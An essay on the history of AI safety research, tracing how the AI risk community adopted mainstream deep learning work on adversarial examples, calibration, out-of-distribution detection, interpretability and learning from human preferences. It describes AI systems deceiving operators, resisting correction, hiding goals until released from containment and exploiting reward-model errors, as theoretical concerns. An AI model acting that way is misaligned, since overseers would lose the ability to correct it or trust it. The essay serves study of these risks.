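# Why the AI Risk Community Was Slow to Adopt Mainstream Deep Learning Safety Work

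## The two groups and the research in question

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. Between about 2013 and 2018, two groups worked on this problem, mostly separately. The AI risk community consisted of researchers, funders and writers whose stated aim was to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The other group consisted of machine learning researchers, scattered across universities and company laboratories, who studied why deep networks fail under attack or give wrong answers with high confidence, and what happens inside them. Most of these researchers had no stated interest in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their research is the mainstream safety-relevant work of the period. The AI risk community adopted much of it, some parts almost at once and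 others years late.

A deep network is a program with many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its rules come from training instead of being written by hand. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights, the numbers that connect the units, until the outputs are right. The idea is decades old, but as Burden et al. (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, it took off in 2012, when better hardware let researchers train much larger networks.

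### The AI risk community

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the community's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. It originally planned to build a safe advanced AI but later turned to studying the dangers of such a system, though Burden et al. could not date the change exactly. In 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including threats from AI. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought those threats to wide public attention.

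Money and publicity came from newer groups. The Future of Life Institute gave research grants and, in 2015, organised an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which about 8,600 people signed. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which donations and careers do the most good, supplied recruits and donors. Its largest funder in this field was Open Philanthropy, led by Holden Karnofsky.

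A few researchers had ties to both groups. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems that experimenters could start on with existing systems. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported one of them, Paul Christiano. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, also had ties to both groups. MIRI's researchers knew his early mathematical measure of machine intelligence well.

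*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's own programme of mathematical work on idealised reasoning, decision and self-reference. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct it when they need to.

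These people feared superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Their argument starts from the claim that machines will eventually exceed humans in general reasoning, perhaps suddenly, since a machine good enough at designing machines could improve itself. It adds Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The most important step is that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if somebody switches the system off or changes its goals. So a superintelligent system built to make paperclips would have reason to take over the material and energy that people live on, and to stop them from interfering, even if it had no malice towards them. The danger depends on how capable the system is. When a weak system pursues the wrong objective,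 its makers notice and repair it, but Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter-than-human system to have incentives to deceive its operators and resist the repair. They also thought such systems were probably decades away.

The argument has had critics, including sympathetic ones. According to Burden et al., Ben Garfinkel objected that a property shared by most possible designs need not appear in the designs people choose. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet aeroplanes fly with them all shut because engineers have strong reasons to shut them. Burden et al. grant that engineers may likewise notice and correct bad behaviour if progress is gradual, but they think the case for concern remains plausible. "Plausible" is a fair description, because the argument doesn't establish a probability and, in 2014, it concerned machines that nobody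 could examine.

### Adversarial examples

Existing models already failed in ways that people could examine. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled correctly. For each one, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing, and every search succeeded. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", though each looked the same as the original to a person. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working when a person or an automatic search looks for such inputs.

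The first search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and how steeply. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, as plus or minus one, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

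A model with no layers shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If each input goes up by 0.01 where its weight is positive and down by 0.01 where its weight is negative, each change raises the output by only 0.001, but the total increase is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.03. In general, when every input changes by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. A photograph has far more than 1,000 inputs, so the change to each can be too small to see.

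Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. People could still read the digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training a network on such images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though its confidence in the remaining mistakes was still high.

This surprised people for several reasons. The networks did very well on test images they had never seen, and people had assumed that a change too small to notice would not alter a network's answer. Random noise had not revealed the weakness either. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to digits that they were hardly legible, the classifier still got half of them right, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Even more surprisingly, many images made to fool one network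 also fooled networks that had different designs or were trained on entirely separate data, so it was hard to blame a quirk of one training run.

The explanation from linearity was unexpected because, as *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes, researchers at the time commonly thought of deep networks as highly non-linear. It has not held up entirely. In experiments reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks behaved less linearly along the direction of attack than along random directions, which contradicts the theory's underlying assumption. The formula is still an effective attack that takes little computation, but the sum above does not fully explain why it works so well in a deep network.

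### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A model's errors are less dangerous if it assigns them low confidence. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and a model is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer network of a recent type on the same set of small images. The newer network was more accurate but badly overconfident, while the older one's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

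Guo and colleagues argue that large networks become overconfident because, even after a network labels nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by moving its probabilities closer to certainty. Adjusting a single number after training corrected most of this overconfidence. They had driverless cars and medical diagnosis in mind, where a system with low confidence in its prediction should rely on another sensor or call a doctor.

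That repair assumes that the data in use resemble the training data. Often they differ, which is called distributional shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The network could not answer "none of these", so it named a digit, with an average confidence of 91%. The confidence scores were still of some use, because a correctly read digit scored higher than a patch of noise about 90% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the pair with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their simple test as a baseline that was still not easy to beat.

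Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had gone further and evolved images specifically to fool networks. Their program made random changes to a population of pictures and kept those that a network scored most highly. The results looked like static or abstract patterns, but networks labelled some of them as digits or familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. When the researchers retrained a digit network to reject the fooling images, the program produced new ones that fooled the retrained network.

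Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know how computer vision differs from human vision. Hendrycks and Gimpel had mixed motives. They wrote about medicine, but they also cited *Concrete Problems* and called error detection a great concern for AI safety. By late 2016, the line between the two groups was already unclear in places, so sorting papers by motive takes some judgement.

### Looking inside the network

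Interpretability is research into what a trained network computes internally and why it gives the outputs it does. One early method, feature visualisation, uses almost the same arithmetic as an adversarial attack. The researcher picks one unit of the network, or one output label, and starts from an image of random noise. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to activate it more strongly. After many small steps, the image shows what the unit or label responds to.

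In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a network to generate images of dumbbells, and the dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images may never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Accuracy scores would not have revealed this, because associating dumbbells with arms does no harm on ordinary photographs and may even help. They saw the method as a way to catch faults in training, and possibly as a tool for artists.

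The procedure never gave a clear view of what a network had learned. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that without some constraint to keep the image natural, it produces noisy patterns closely related to adversarial examples, and the constraints can themselves mislead. The same article shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Szegedy and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in their 2013 paper, where random combinations of units seemed to carry as much meaning as single units. That finding drew less notice than the paper's adversarial examples.

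### Learning goals from people

Some tasks are hard to specify even though people recognise them easily. Roboticists faced this problem long before deep learning, and one solution was to have the machine infer the task from an expert's example. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) taught a model helicopter to perform flips, rolls and loops. A human pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times. Each flight had different flaws, so the program could treat the better attempts as noisy copies of a single intended path and infer that path. The helicopter then flew as well as the pilot, and often better. The method used no deep network, and the researchers wanted better helicopter control.

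Demonstrations are no help where nobody can perform the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people only to compare. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts human approval, and a second network learned to act so as to maximise the predicted score. The reward model gives each clip a total, R₁ or R₂, and the chance that a person prefers the first is taken to be

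exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. With about an hour of human feedback, the simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which people can judge at a glance but which is hard to capture in a hand-written scoring rule.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," a joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind, cites Bostrom's worry about misaligned objectives as part of its motivation. It also credits the basic approach to earlier researchers, who had been teaching machines from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, in much simpler settings. The paper connected a mainstream line of work with the AI risk community's concerns fairly early.

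The experiment also shows why adversarial robustness should matter to someone worried about an AI's goals. The network that learns to act is, in effect, searching for whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour itُ scores highly by mistake. Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting human comparisons during training, partly to prevent the network from exploiting those mistakes.

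### One problem, two literatures

Both groups studied systems that do what nobody intended, and they used some of the same examples. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the limits of testing with an evolutionary program meant to produce an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. *Concrete Problems* cites the same experiment.

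Yet for years the two groups worked largely apart. In *Concrete Problems* (2016), Amodei and colleagues listed FHI and MIRI under "Futurist Community" and wrote that they had "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning." Even that paper treated attacks on machine learning systems, and how to understand what such systems are doing, as related topics outside its five main problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) later brought nearly all of these topics into a single research agenda, including adversarial attacks, calibration, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the learning of human values.

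Someone who feared that machines would deceive their operators could reasonably doubt that research on mislabelled photographs had much to teach. A lack of acquaintance between the two groups cannot fully explain the slow adoption. The acknowledgements of *Concrete Problems* list Karnofsky, Toby Ord of FHI and Jessica Taylor of MIRI alongside Ian Goodfellow, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, three of the people who had reported the first adversarial examples in deep networks two and a half years earlier.

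## How long the delay was, topic by topic

Members of the AI risk community could know mainstream researchers without taking up their work. Taking it up could mean reading and citing it, doing some of it themselves, and paying others to do more, and these steps came at different times for different topics. Research agendas are the best evidence for the first step because they list the problems a group considers important and the work it has read on each one.

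Four agendas cover the years up to the start of 2017. MIRI wrote one in 2014 and another in 2016. The Future of Life Institute issued its research priorities in January 2015 and a much larger map of the field two years later. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still compared its own research directions with those of MIRI's first agenda, the Institute's priorities and *Concrete Problems*.

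### What the agendas cited

Soares and Fallenstein cite more than fifty works in MIRI's 2014 agenda, but none on adversarial examples or neural networks. The same is true of a revised version, which cites MIRI reports from 2015. The only paper they cite from the four lines of mainstream research is Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's (2000) on inverse reinforcement learning, a way for a machine to infer what someone wants from how that person behaves.

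Soares and Fallenstein described a version of distributional shift under the name "ambiguity identification". Suppose a system learns human values from many scenes of happy people labelled good and suffering people labelled bad. It might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and start building cheerful animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that notices when its training data cannot settle such a question and asks its operators. They acknowledged that the problem also arises outside value learning, but referred readers only to another MIRI report for further discussion.

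The Institute's document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), came a few weeks later. None of its 95 references is about adversarial examples. Its security section covers machine learning as a tool for detecting intruders and malicious software, but doesn't mention that an attacker might fool the learned model itself. The works it cites on checking neural networks date from 2006 to 2010, before the deep learning boom. Russell and his coauthors did ask how a machine's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to "radically new contexts", and said that little work existed on the question. On learning from people, by contrast, they could cite Russell's own papers from 1998 and 2000.

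*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a published version, still has nothing on adversarial examples in its research sections. But most of its text is unchanged from January 2015, so it is weak evidence of what the three knew a year later.

Somebody at the Institute had read the first paper, by Szegedy and colleagues (2013). It is number 121 of the 137 references in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the priorities that the Institute produced for people who might apply for its grants. The survey cites the paper in one research question, about how the instability of deep networks might affect deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Applicants could study what new risks the instability would create, and whether an agent should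 need two distinct perspectives on a situation before it decides what the situation is.

This is the earliest citation of the adversarial examples literature in any of these documents, though its date is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute posted the survey on its website on 25 January 2016, but it posted the priorities document the same day, a year after that document was last updated, so the survey may also be older than its posting date. Early 2015 seems more likely, because the survey has no references later than 2015 and addresses possible applicants to a programme that made its first awards that year. The citation shows that a contributor had noticed the paper and thought it relevant, but it appears in one question among many, on topics as varied as the safety of terminal emulators and the public's likely reaction to self-driving taxis, so it doesn't show that the Institute gave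 the topic much weight.

MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (AAMLS), was very different from its first. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked for safety problems in systems resembling the machine learning of the day. They cite papers from June 2016, so they finished it about a year and a half after Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's paper on adversarial examples. AAMLS cites that paper in three places: as evidence that neural networks are overconfident, as one of several works on what networks represent internally, and in a discussion of what it calls "conservative concepts". It does not cite the 2013 paper that started research on adversarial examples.

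The discussion of conservative concepts is the most important of the three. If a system is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and is then told to make whatever it is most confident is a screwdriver, it may produce something that scores very highly but that nobody would want. This can happen because the other objects cover few of the strange things a thorough search could find. Taylor and colleagues connect this problem to Goodfellow and colleagues' results. They add that training on adversarial examples had not solved it, partly because people may find it hard to label such odd objects correctly.

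By mid-2016, MIRI researchers had published a clear reason for someone worried about superintelligence to care about adversarial robustness. So unfamiliarity with adversarial examples, or a failure to see the connection, can't explain what happened at MIRI afterward.

The Institute's map of the field, Richard Mallah's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, followed on 2 January 2017. Written as material for a conference, it borrows heavily from *Concrete Problems* and both MIRI agendas and lists more than 430 references. It has a heading for "Adversarial ML" in the part on security, ten subheadings under robustness to distributional shift, and further headings for interpretability and for learning rewards from people. The map therefore covered all four lines of mainstream research, three years after the first paper on adversarial examples. It also has headings for infinite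 ethics and whole brain emulation, so the presence of a heading does not show that anyone was working on the topic.

A smaller sign of awareness is MIRI's newsletter for March 2017, which the Future of Life Institute reposted. Its list of nine news items and links includes an OpenAI post about adversarial examples and a piece by Paul Christiano, by then a researcher at OpenAI, that names "reliability and robustness" as one of three directions for work on controlling AI. Adding a link takes little effort, but the newsletter brought the subject to the attention of people who followed MIRI's work.

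### From reading to research

The community did not work on these topics in the order it cited them. Learning from people went from proposal to experiment quickly, and people motivated by AI risk did much of the work. In late 2015 Christiano wrote a series of blog posts about systems that choose the actions a human overseer would approve of. Mainstream researchers had similar ideas. Taylor and colleagues point to TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, in which a learner seeks a human trainer's immediate approval. They also thank Christiano for many of the ideas behind AAMLS, especially those about imitating people and helping an overseer judge what a system has done.

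This line of work also received early funding. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. One project was to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved, which is close to what Christiano was describing at the time. The applicant noted that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that some tasks might be too complex for an unaided operator to judge.

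Christiano and colleagues published their backflip experiment in 2017, within two years of the blog posts. Christiano, who was motivated by AI risk, took a small existing line of work, combined it with deep networks with help from colleagues at two leading laboratories, and advanced mainstream research. This is evidence against the view that the community waited for mainstream researchers to finish the work and then imported the result.

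The AI risk community had wanted interpretability for longer. Luke Muehlhauser had written about transparency in safety-critical systems for MIRI in August 2013, four months before the first paper on adversarial examples. In the Institute's survey, transparency matters because a superintelligent system in a secure container might hide its goals until someone lets it out. Its operators would need to read its beliefs well enough to notice when it first thinks of deceiving them. The contributors judged that this ability might matter even more than the container.

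None of this drew on mainstream methods for interpreting deep networks, which began to appear around the same time. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman described one way of visualising image classifiers in December 2013. Taylor and colleagues cited that paper and more than a dozen others in 2016. They called such work a good first step, but said it did not yet offer a way to deal with a capable system that tries to mislead the people inspecting it. Chris Olah, later a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had been doing this kind of research at Google since at least 2015. Whether the AI risk community was late to interpretability depends on whether Olah counts as a member in 2015, which is unclear from the documents.

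MIRI described the problem of unfamiliar inputs in 2014 and took up the mainstream literature on it in 2016. Taylor and colleagues recount a story from Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose laboratory trained a classifier to tell insects apart on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate, but it relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because each kind of insect had been put on slides on a different day. A safe system would detect that its training examples didn't show whether to classify by insect or by bubble size, and would ask which was intended.

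Taylor and colleagues reviewed several mainstream methods for this and found most of them too weak. One, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time. They rejected this level of reliability because even one error might be very harmful, and they wanted a system that, after some period, makes "zero significant mistakes". The method that came closest was KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, answers when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. If one of the hypotheses is right, the learner asks only a limited number of times and makes no critical errors. Efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses, so the method was of no use for a deep network.

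A few months later Hendrycks and Gimpel, who worked outside the organisations that had written the agendas, tested confidence scores on real deep networks. Their test was much rougher and came with no guarantees, but other researchers could run it and improve on it.

The delay was longest for adversarial robustness. The Institute's survey cited work on it before any of these documents cited mainstream work on the confidence or the inner workings of deep networks, and Taylor and colleagues explained why it mattered. But *Concrete Problems* did not include it among its five main problems, and MIRI soon put most of its effort elsewhere. OpenAI, which employed people from both groups, was writing about robustness by early 2017. Most of the community's own research on it came after 2018.

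| Line of work | Early mainstream work | First citation in these documents | Early research by people with a stated interest in AI risk, or ties to those who had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | The Institute's survey, 2015 or January 2016 | OpenAI, by March 2017 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 |
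| Interpretability | Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015 |
| Learning from people | Ng and Russell, 2000 | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |

Comparing topics over the same few years is fairer than simply subtracting dates, because MIRI had no technical agenda to cite anything in before 2014, and deep networks only became powerful around 2012. Subtracting dates would give learning from people the longest delay, at 14 years to the first citation and 17 to the first experiment, although the community took up that topic most willingly.

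Funding didn't follow the expected order either, since the Institute's grants came in 2015, before most of the citations. Its priorities document summarised what the programme covered, and the survey invited proposals on the instability of deep networks, reading a system's goals from outside, and the generalisation of concepts. Money for robustness work may therefore have been available as soon as anyone in the community cited that work. A shortage of willing funders cannot be the whole reason for the delay, although an invitation in a long list may not have attracted many applicants.

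### How fast was the mainstream?

Mainstream researchers also took time to take up adversarial examples, which puts the delay of two or three years in context. The best-known paper of the following year came in December 2014, and two of its three authors, Goodfellow and Szegedy, had also worked on the first one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, newcomers to the subject, published their fooling images at about the same time. Outsiders therefore took about a year to produce prominent related work, even though an older field already studied attacks on spam filters and similar systems. By 2018 there was enough research for a long survey of attacks in computer vision alone.

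Against that baseline, the AI risk community was not far behind in its reading. The first citation in the Institute's documents came between one and two years after the discovery, and MIRI's first came after about two and a half years. The two groups diverged between 2016 and 2018, when mainstream researchers expanded a handful of papers into a literature, while most of the AI risk community's writing on robustness consisted of passages in agendas.

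### Is "slow" a fair word?

There is a good case against calling the community slow. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark finished their research priorities in January 2015, the literature on adversarial examples in deep networks amounted to a few papers, some only weeks old, so leaving them out was hardly negligent. The community also had only a handful of researchers, who could not work on everything they cited. In two of the four lines of work, people who belonged to both groups were doing some of the most prominent research. Calling the community slow also assumes that it should have taken up this work, whose relevance to superintelligence was open to doubt.

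These points are mostly right about citing but much less convincing about research. A small staff limits how much a community can do in total, but it doesn't explain why some topics got more attention than others. There was a large joint experiment on learning from people, but only a few paragraphs on robustness. Doubt about relevance is a possible reason for the delay, so it can't also be evidence that there was no delay. Taylor and colleagues also did not share this doubt in 2016, since they had explained the relevance themselves.

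The AI risk community arguably had more reason than the mainstream to hurry. A company that sorts photographs can tolerate errors that turn up only when somebody looks for them, but such errors are unacceptable if machines will search very hard for ways to satisfy a learned goal, as the community expected. So it is fair to call the community slow on adversarial robustness, and partly fair on unfamiliar inputs, where MIRI stated the problem early and others ran the experiments. The description is doubtful for interpretability and wrong for learning from people.

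### Testing an explanation

Many explanations for this pattern sound plausible, and several could be true at once. Four kinds of evidence help to separate them.

One kind of evidence is the reasons people gave at the time. Soares and Fallenstein left program verification, which means proving that software does what it should, out of the 2014 agenda even though they considered it crucial. They explained that "a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic". This is direct evidence of a deliberate choice, and it shows that a gap in a reference list doesn't always mean ignorance. They never mention adversarial examples, so anyone who thinks they made the same choice there has to infer it.

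Timing can rule out explanations, because a cause has to be present for as long as the delay lasts, and adoption should follow once it goes away. Ignorance of the literature could explain why MIRI's first agenda doesn't mention it, but not the lack of research after 2016, since MIRI researchers had cited and understood the papers by then.

The four lines of research were not equally late, so a cause that affected all mainstream research equally can't explain the delays by itself. A general distrust of deep learning, for example, would have held back Christiano's experiment as much as research on robustness. One obvious possible explanation for the difference is that certain people brought their topics with them, as Russell did with inverse reinforcement learning and Olah with interpretability.

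The delay also differed between organisations. If a belief common at MIRI caused it, MIRI should have been later than OpenAI or the Future of Life Institute. MIRI was later than both on adversarial examples, though it was reading about them only slightly later. The comparison is less reliable because the organisations shared people and ideas. The Institute's survey drew on MIRI's technical agenda, and its acknowledgements include Soares and Yudkowsky. Taylor, Soares and Christiano gave Mallah comments on the 2017 map.

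Recollections are another source, but they deserve less weight than documents from the period. People now know that deep learning came to dominate the field, so they can easily misremember having expected it, or remember a better reason for missing it than their actual reason at the time. People who have since changed their minds may also make their old view sound sillier than it was. An agenda from 2014 has neither problem because it was written before anyone could know what would happen next.

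Documents can mislead too, because people write agendas partly to attract recruits and donors, and are unlikely to admit in them that they found a subject boring or disliked the people who worked on it. People's recollections may be the only evidence of such private reasons. They are most useful when the speaker has nothing to gain from the story, or when they include something others can check, such as a talk, an email or a rejected grant application.

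## The belief that a superintelligence would correct its own mistakes

Someone in the AI risk community could read every paper on adversarial examples and still decide that they had little to do with catastrophe. On this view, catastrophe comes from a capable system with the wrong goal, while a network that misreads a photograph has a problem with perception. A capable system would have reason to improve its own perception, because seeing accurately helps with almost any goal. So researchers who correct these errors are doing work that the system would eventually do itself, and the main risk stays as large as before.

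If people believed that a superintelligence would correct its own mistakes, that would explain why the community read about adversarial robustness fairly early but did so little about it, and why learning from people, which is research on goals, got much more attention.

### Wrong goals and poor competence

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel at the wrong house because it misreads a 7 as a 1. It has the goal its owner intended but lacks competence, so better vision would help it succeed. If its makers instead score it by the number of signatures it collects, and it learns to forge them, the problem is a wrong goal, and better vision would only help it forge signatures more accurately.

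An incompetent machine can still kill people, as when a driverless car fails to see a pedestrian. But a machine that often misreads the world is unlikely to outwit humanity. Robustness research might even make a system with the wrong goal more dangerous by removing its blind spots.

People who say that a superintelligence won't make such errors may believe that an advanced agent would find and remove its own errors, or that errors fade as developers train larger and better networks, even if nobody works on those errors specifically. Experiments on existing models can test whether errors fade with size, but they provide much less evidence about what a superintelligence would do to itself.

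### What MIRI would have left to machines

Soares and Fallenstein stated nearly all of this argument in their 2014 agenda for MIRI. They restricted the agenda to research that "cannot be safely delegated to machines". They expected AI systems to become good at science before reaching superintelligence, and to do much of the remaining computer science. They therefore argued that human researchers should start with the problems that would be dangerous to leave to those systems.

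Soares and Fallenstein gave computer vision as one example of a problem that people could safely leave to a capable automated engineer, which could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first. They added that most intelligent agents "would also have incentives to improve their visual and linguistic abilities", because these abilities help an agent model the world and act in it.

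Their example of a problem that people should not delegate to an AI was designing agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and accept correction. Nobody could safely give this problem, or any other problem in AI, to a highly intelligent agent with incentives to manipulate its programmers.

Their second reason for not leaving some problems to a machine was that people need to understand a task before they can delegate it. Probability theory describes how an ideal reasoner would revise its beliefs, so people could ask a machine for faster approximations to that ideal and know what they were asking for. Before anyone had worked out probability theory, the best they could have asked for was "good ways to revise how confident you are", and nobody could have checked the answer.

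Under this criterion, whether adversarial robustness can be left to the machine depends on what the network does. If the network handles vision, the machine can compare what it sees with what happens next. A robot that misreads a closed door as open will bump into it and has reason to learn from the mistake, so that repair looks safe to delegate. But if the network stores the machine's idea of what people want, no similar event reveals an error. The machine has no incentive to correct an error in its own goal, and people can't fully state what the correct goal would be. Robust learning of human values therefore belongs on the list of problems not to delegate.

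Soares and Fallenstein would probably have agreed, since they included value learning in the agenda. Their criterion gave a reason to set aside research on perception. Although they didn't conclude that adversarial examples could be set aside too, someone else could easily have done so, because nearly all adversarial examples at the time were images that models had misclassified.

### When the goal is itself a learned network

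On 9 December 2017, Ian Goodfellow gave a talk titled *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* at a workshop on aligned AI during NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Alignment here means getting a system to pursue what people want. Goodfellow (2017) argued that anyone who wants to guarantee safety through alignment probably has to solve adversarial robustness first.

Goodfellow began by questioning the distinction between goals and competence. If alignment means learning and respecting human preferences, machine learning researchers had worked on it for decades, because an image classifier learns people's preferences about how to sort pictures. Researchers were now using the same methods to give machines goals, by training networks on human judgements, and those networks would have the same weaknesses as the classifiers.

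According to Goodfellow's slides, maximising a reward puts the parts of a system in "exactly the same situation as adversarial attack". The search for a high score also finds the reward model's mistakes, even if nobody intends to harm the system. One slide gave the example of searching for an image that maximises a model's estimate that people would call it an airplane.

A made-up example shows how an error becomes the best available option. A cleaning robot earns its reward from a network that looks at a photograph of a room and predicts how tidy a person would say it is. The tidiest real room scores 10. For 9,999 of every 10,000 arrangements the robot could produce, the prediction is right. For the one that remains, perhaps a striped towel hung at a certain angle over a pile of rubbish, the network predicts 20, though a person would say 0. If the robot compares n arrangements picked at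 random, the chance that at least one is faulty is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

Whenever the robot finds a faulty arrangement, it chooses it, because 20 is more than 10.

| Arrangements compared | Chance that the robot chooses a faulty one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

The robot nearly always tidies the room if it searches a little, but nearly always hangs up the towel if it searches a lot. In both cases, the reward model would score 99.99% accuracy on an ordinary test using random photographs.

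The second robot sees well. It may represent the towel and the rubbish perfectly and even predict that its owner will be annoyed. Better perception would help it discover sooner that it can hide the rubbish under the towel. The self-correction argument fails here because a capable system has reason to fix errors that reduce its reward, and this error increases it.

Goodfellow also considered two ways out. One was to have the system act cautiously or ask for help when it is unsure what people want, as several alignment proposals did. This depends on the system being unsure at the right moments, and adversarial examples often produce higher confidence than ordinary inputs that the network gets right. The other was to stop maximising and instead imitate things that people had liked before. That is an easier problem, but the image generators of 2017 hadn't solved it either. One of them, trained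 on pictures of cats, had learned that cats come with symbols floating beside them. (Presumably many of the training pictures had captions.)

In the talk, Goodfellow had reservations about the research he was known for. Most papers on adversarial examples limited the attacker to tiny changes in each pixel, and he said that such changes were "not the real problem". For alignment, he thought researchers should study the inputs that a reward maximiser would visit. Anyone who had doubted that pixel attacks had much to do with superintelligence was therefore partly right, but this was a reason to change the research rather than ignore it. Goodfellow also doubted that alignment was the only or the best way to make AI safe, since people have different values and some people have bad ones.

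### What the community said at the time

The idea had precedents before 2017. In lecture slides from October 2016, Goodfellow (2016) described a "universal engineering machine" that would make inventions by searching for the input with the best predicted performance. Earlier that year, Taylor and colleagues at MIRI had used a screwdriver example to connect adversarial examples to the learning of goals.

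Some of the audience needed little persuading by the time of the talk. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a description of the workshop by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, had already listed both robustness to adversarial data and learning what people want among the problems of building reliable systems. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who worked on long-term safety at DeepMind, had followed the research since at least the spring. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, Krakovna (2017) reported that some attacks still worked after someone printed the altered image and photographed it, which could stop driverless cars from recognising pedestrians.

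In *Deep Safety* (2017), a Future of Life Institute report on NIPS, Krakovna named Goodfellow's talk as one of two favourites from the workshop. In Krakovna's summary, an advanced agent could "inadvertently seek out adversarial examples for its reward function". The report attributed this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

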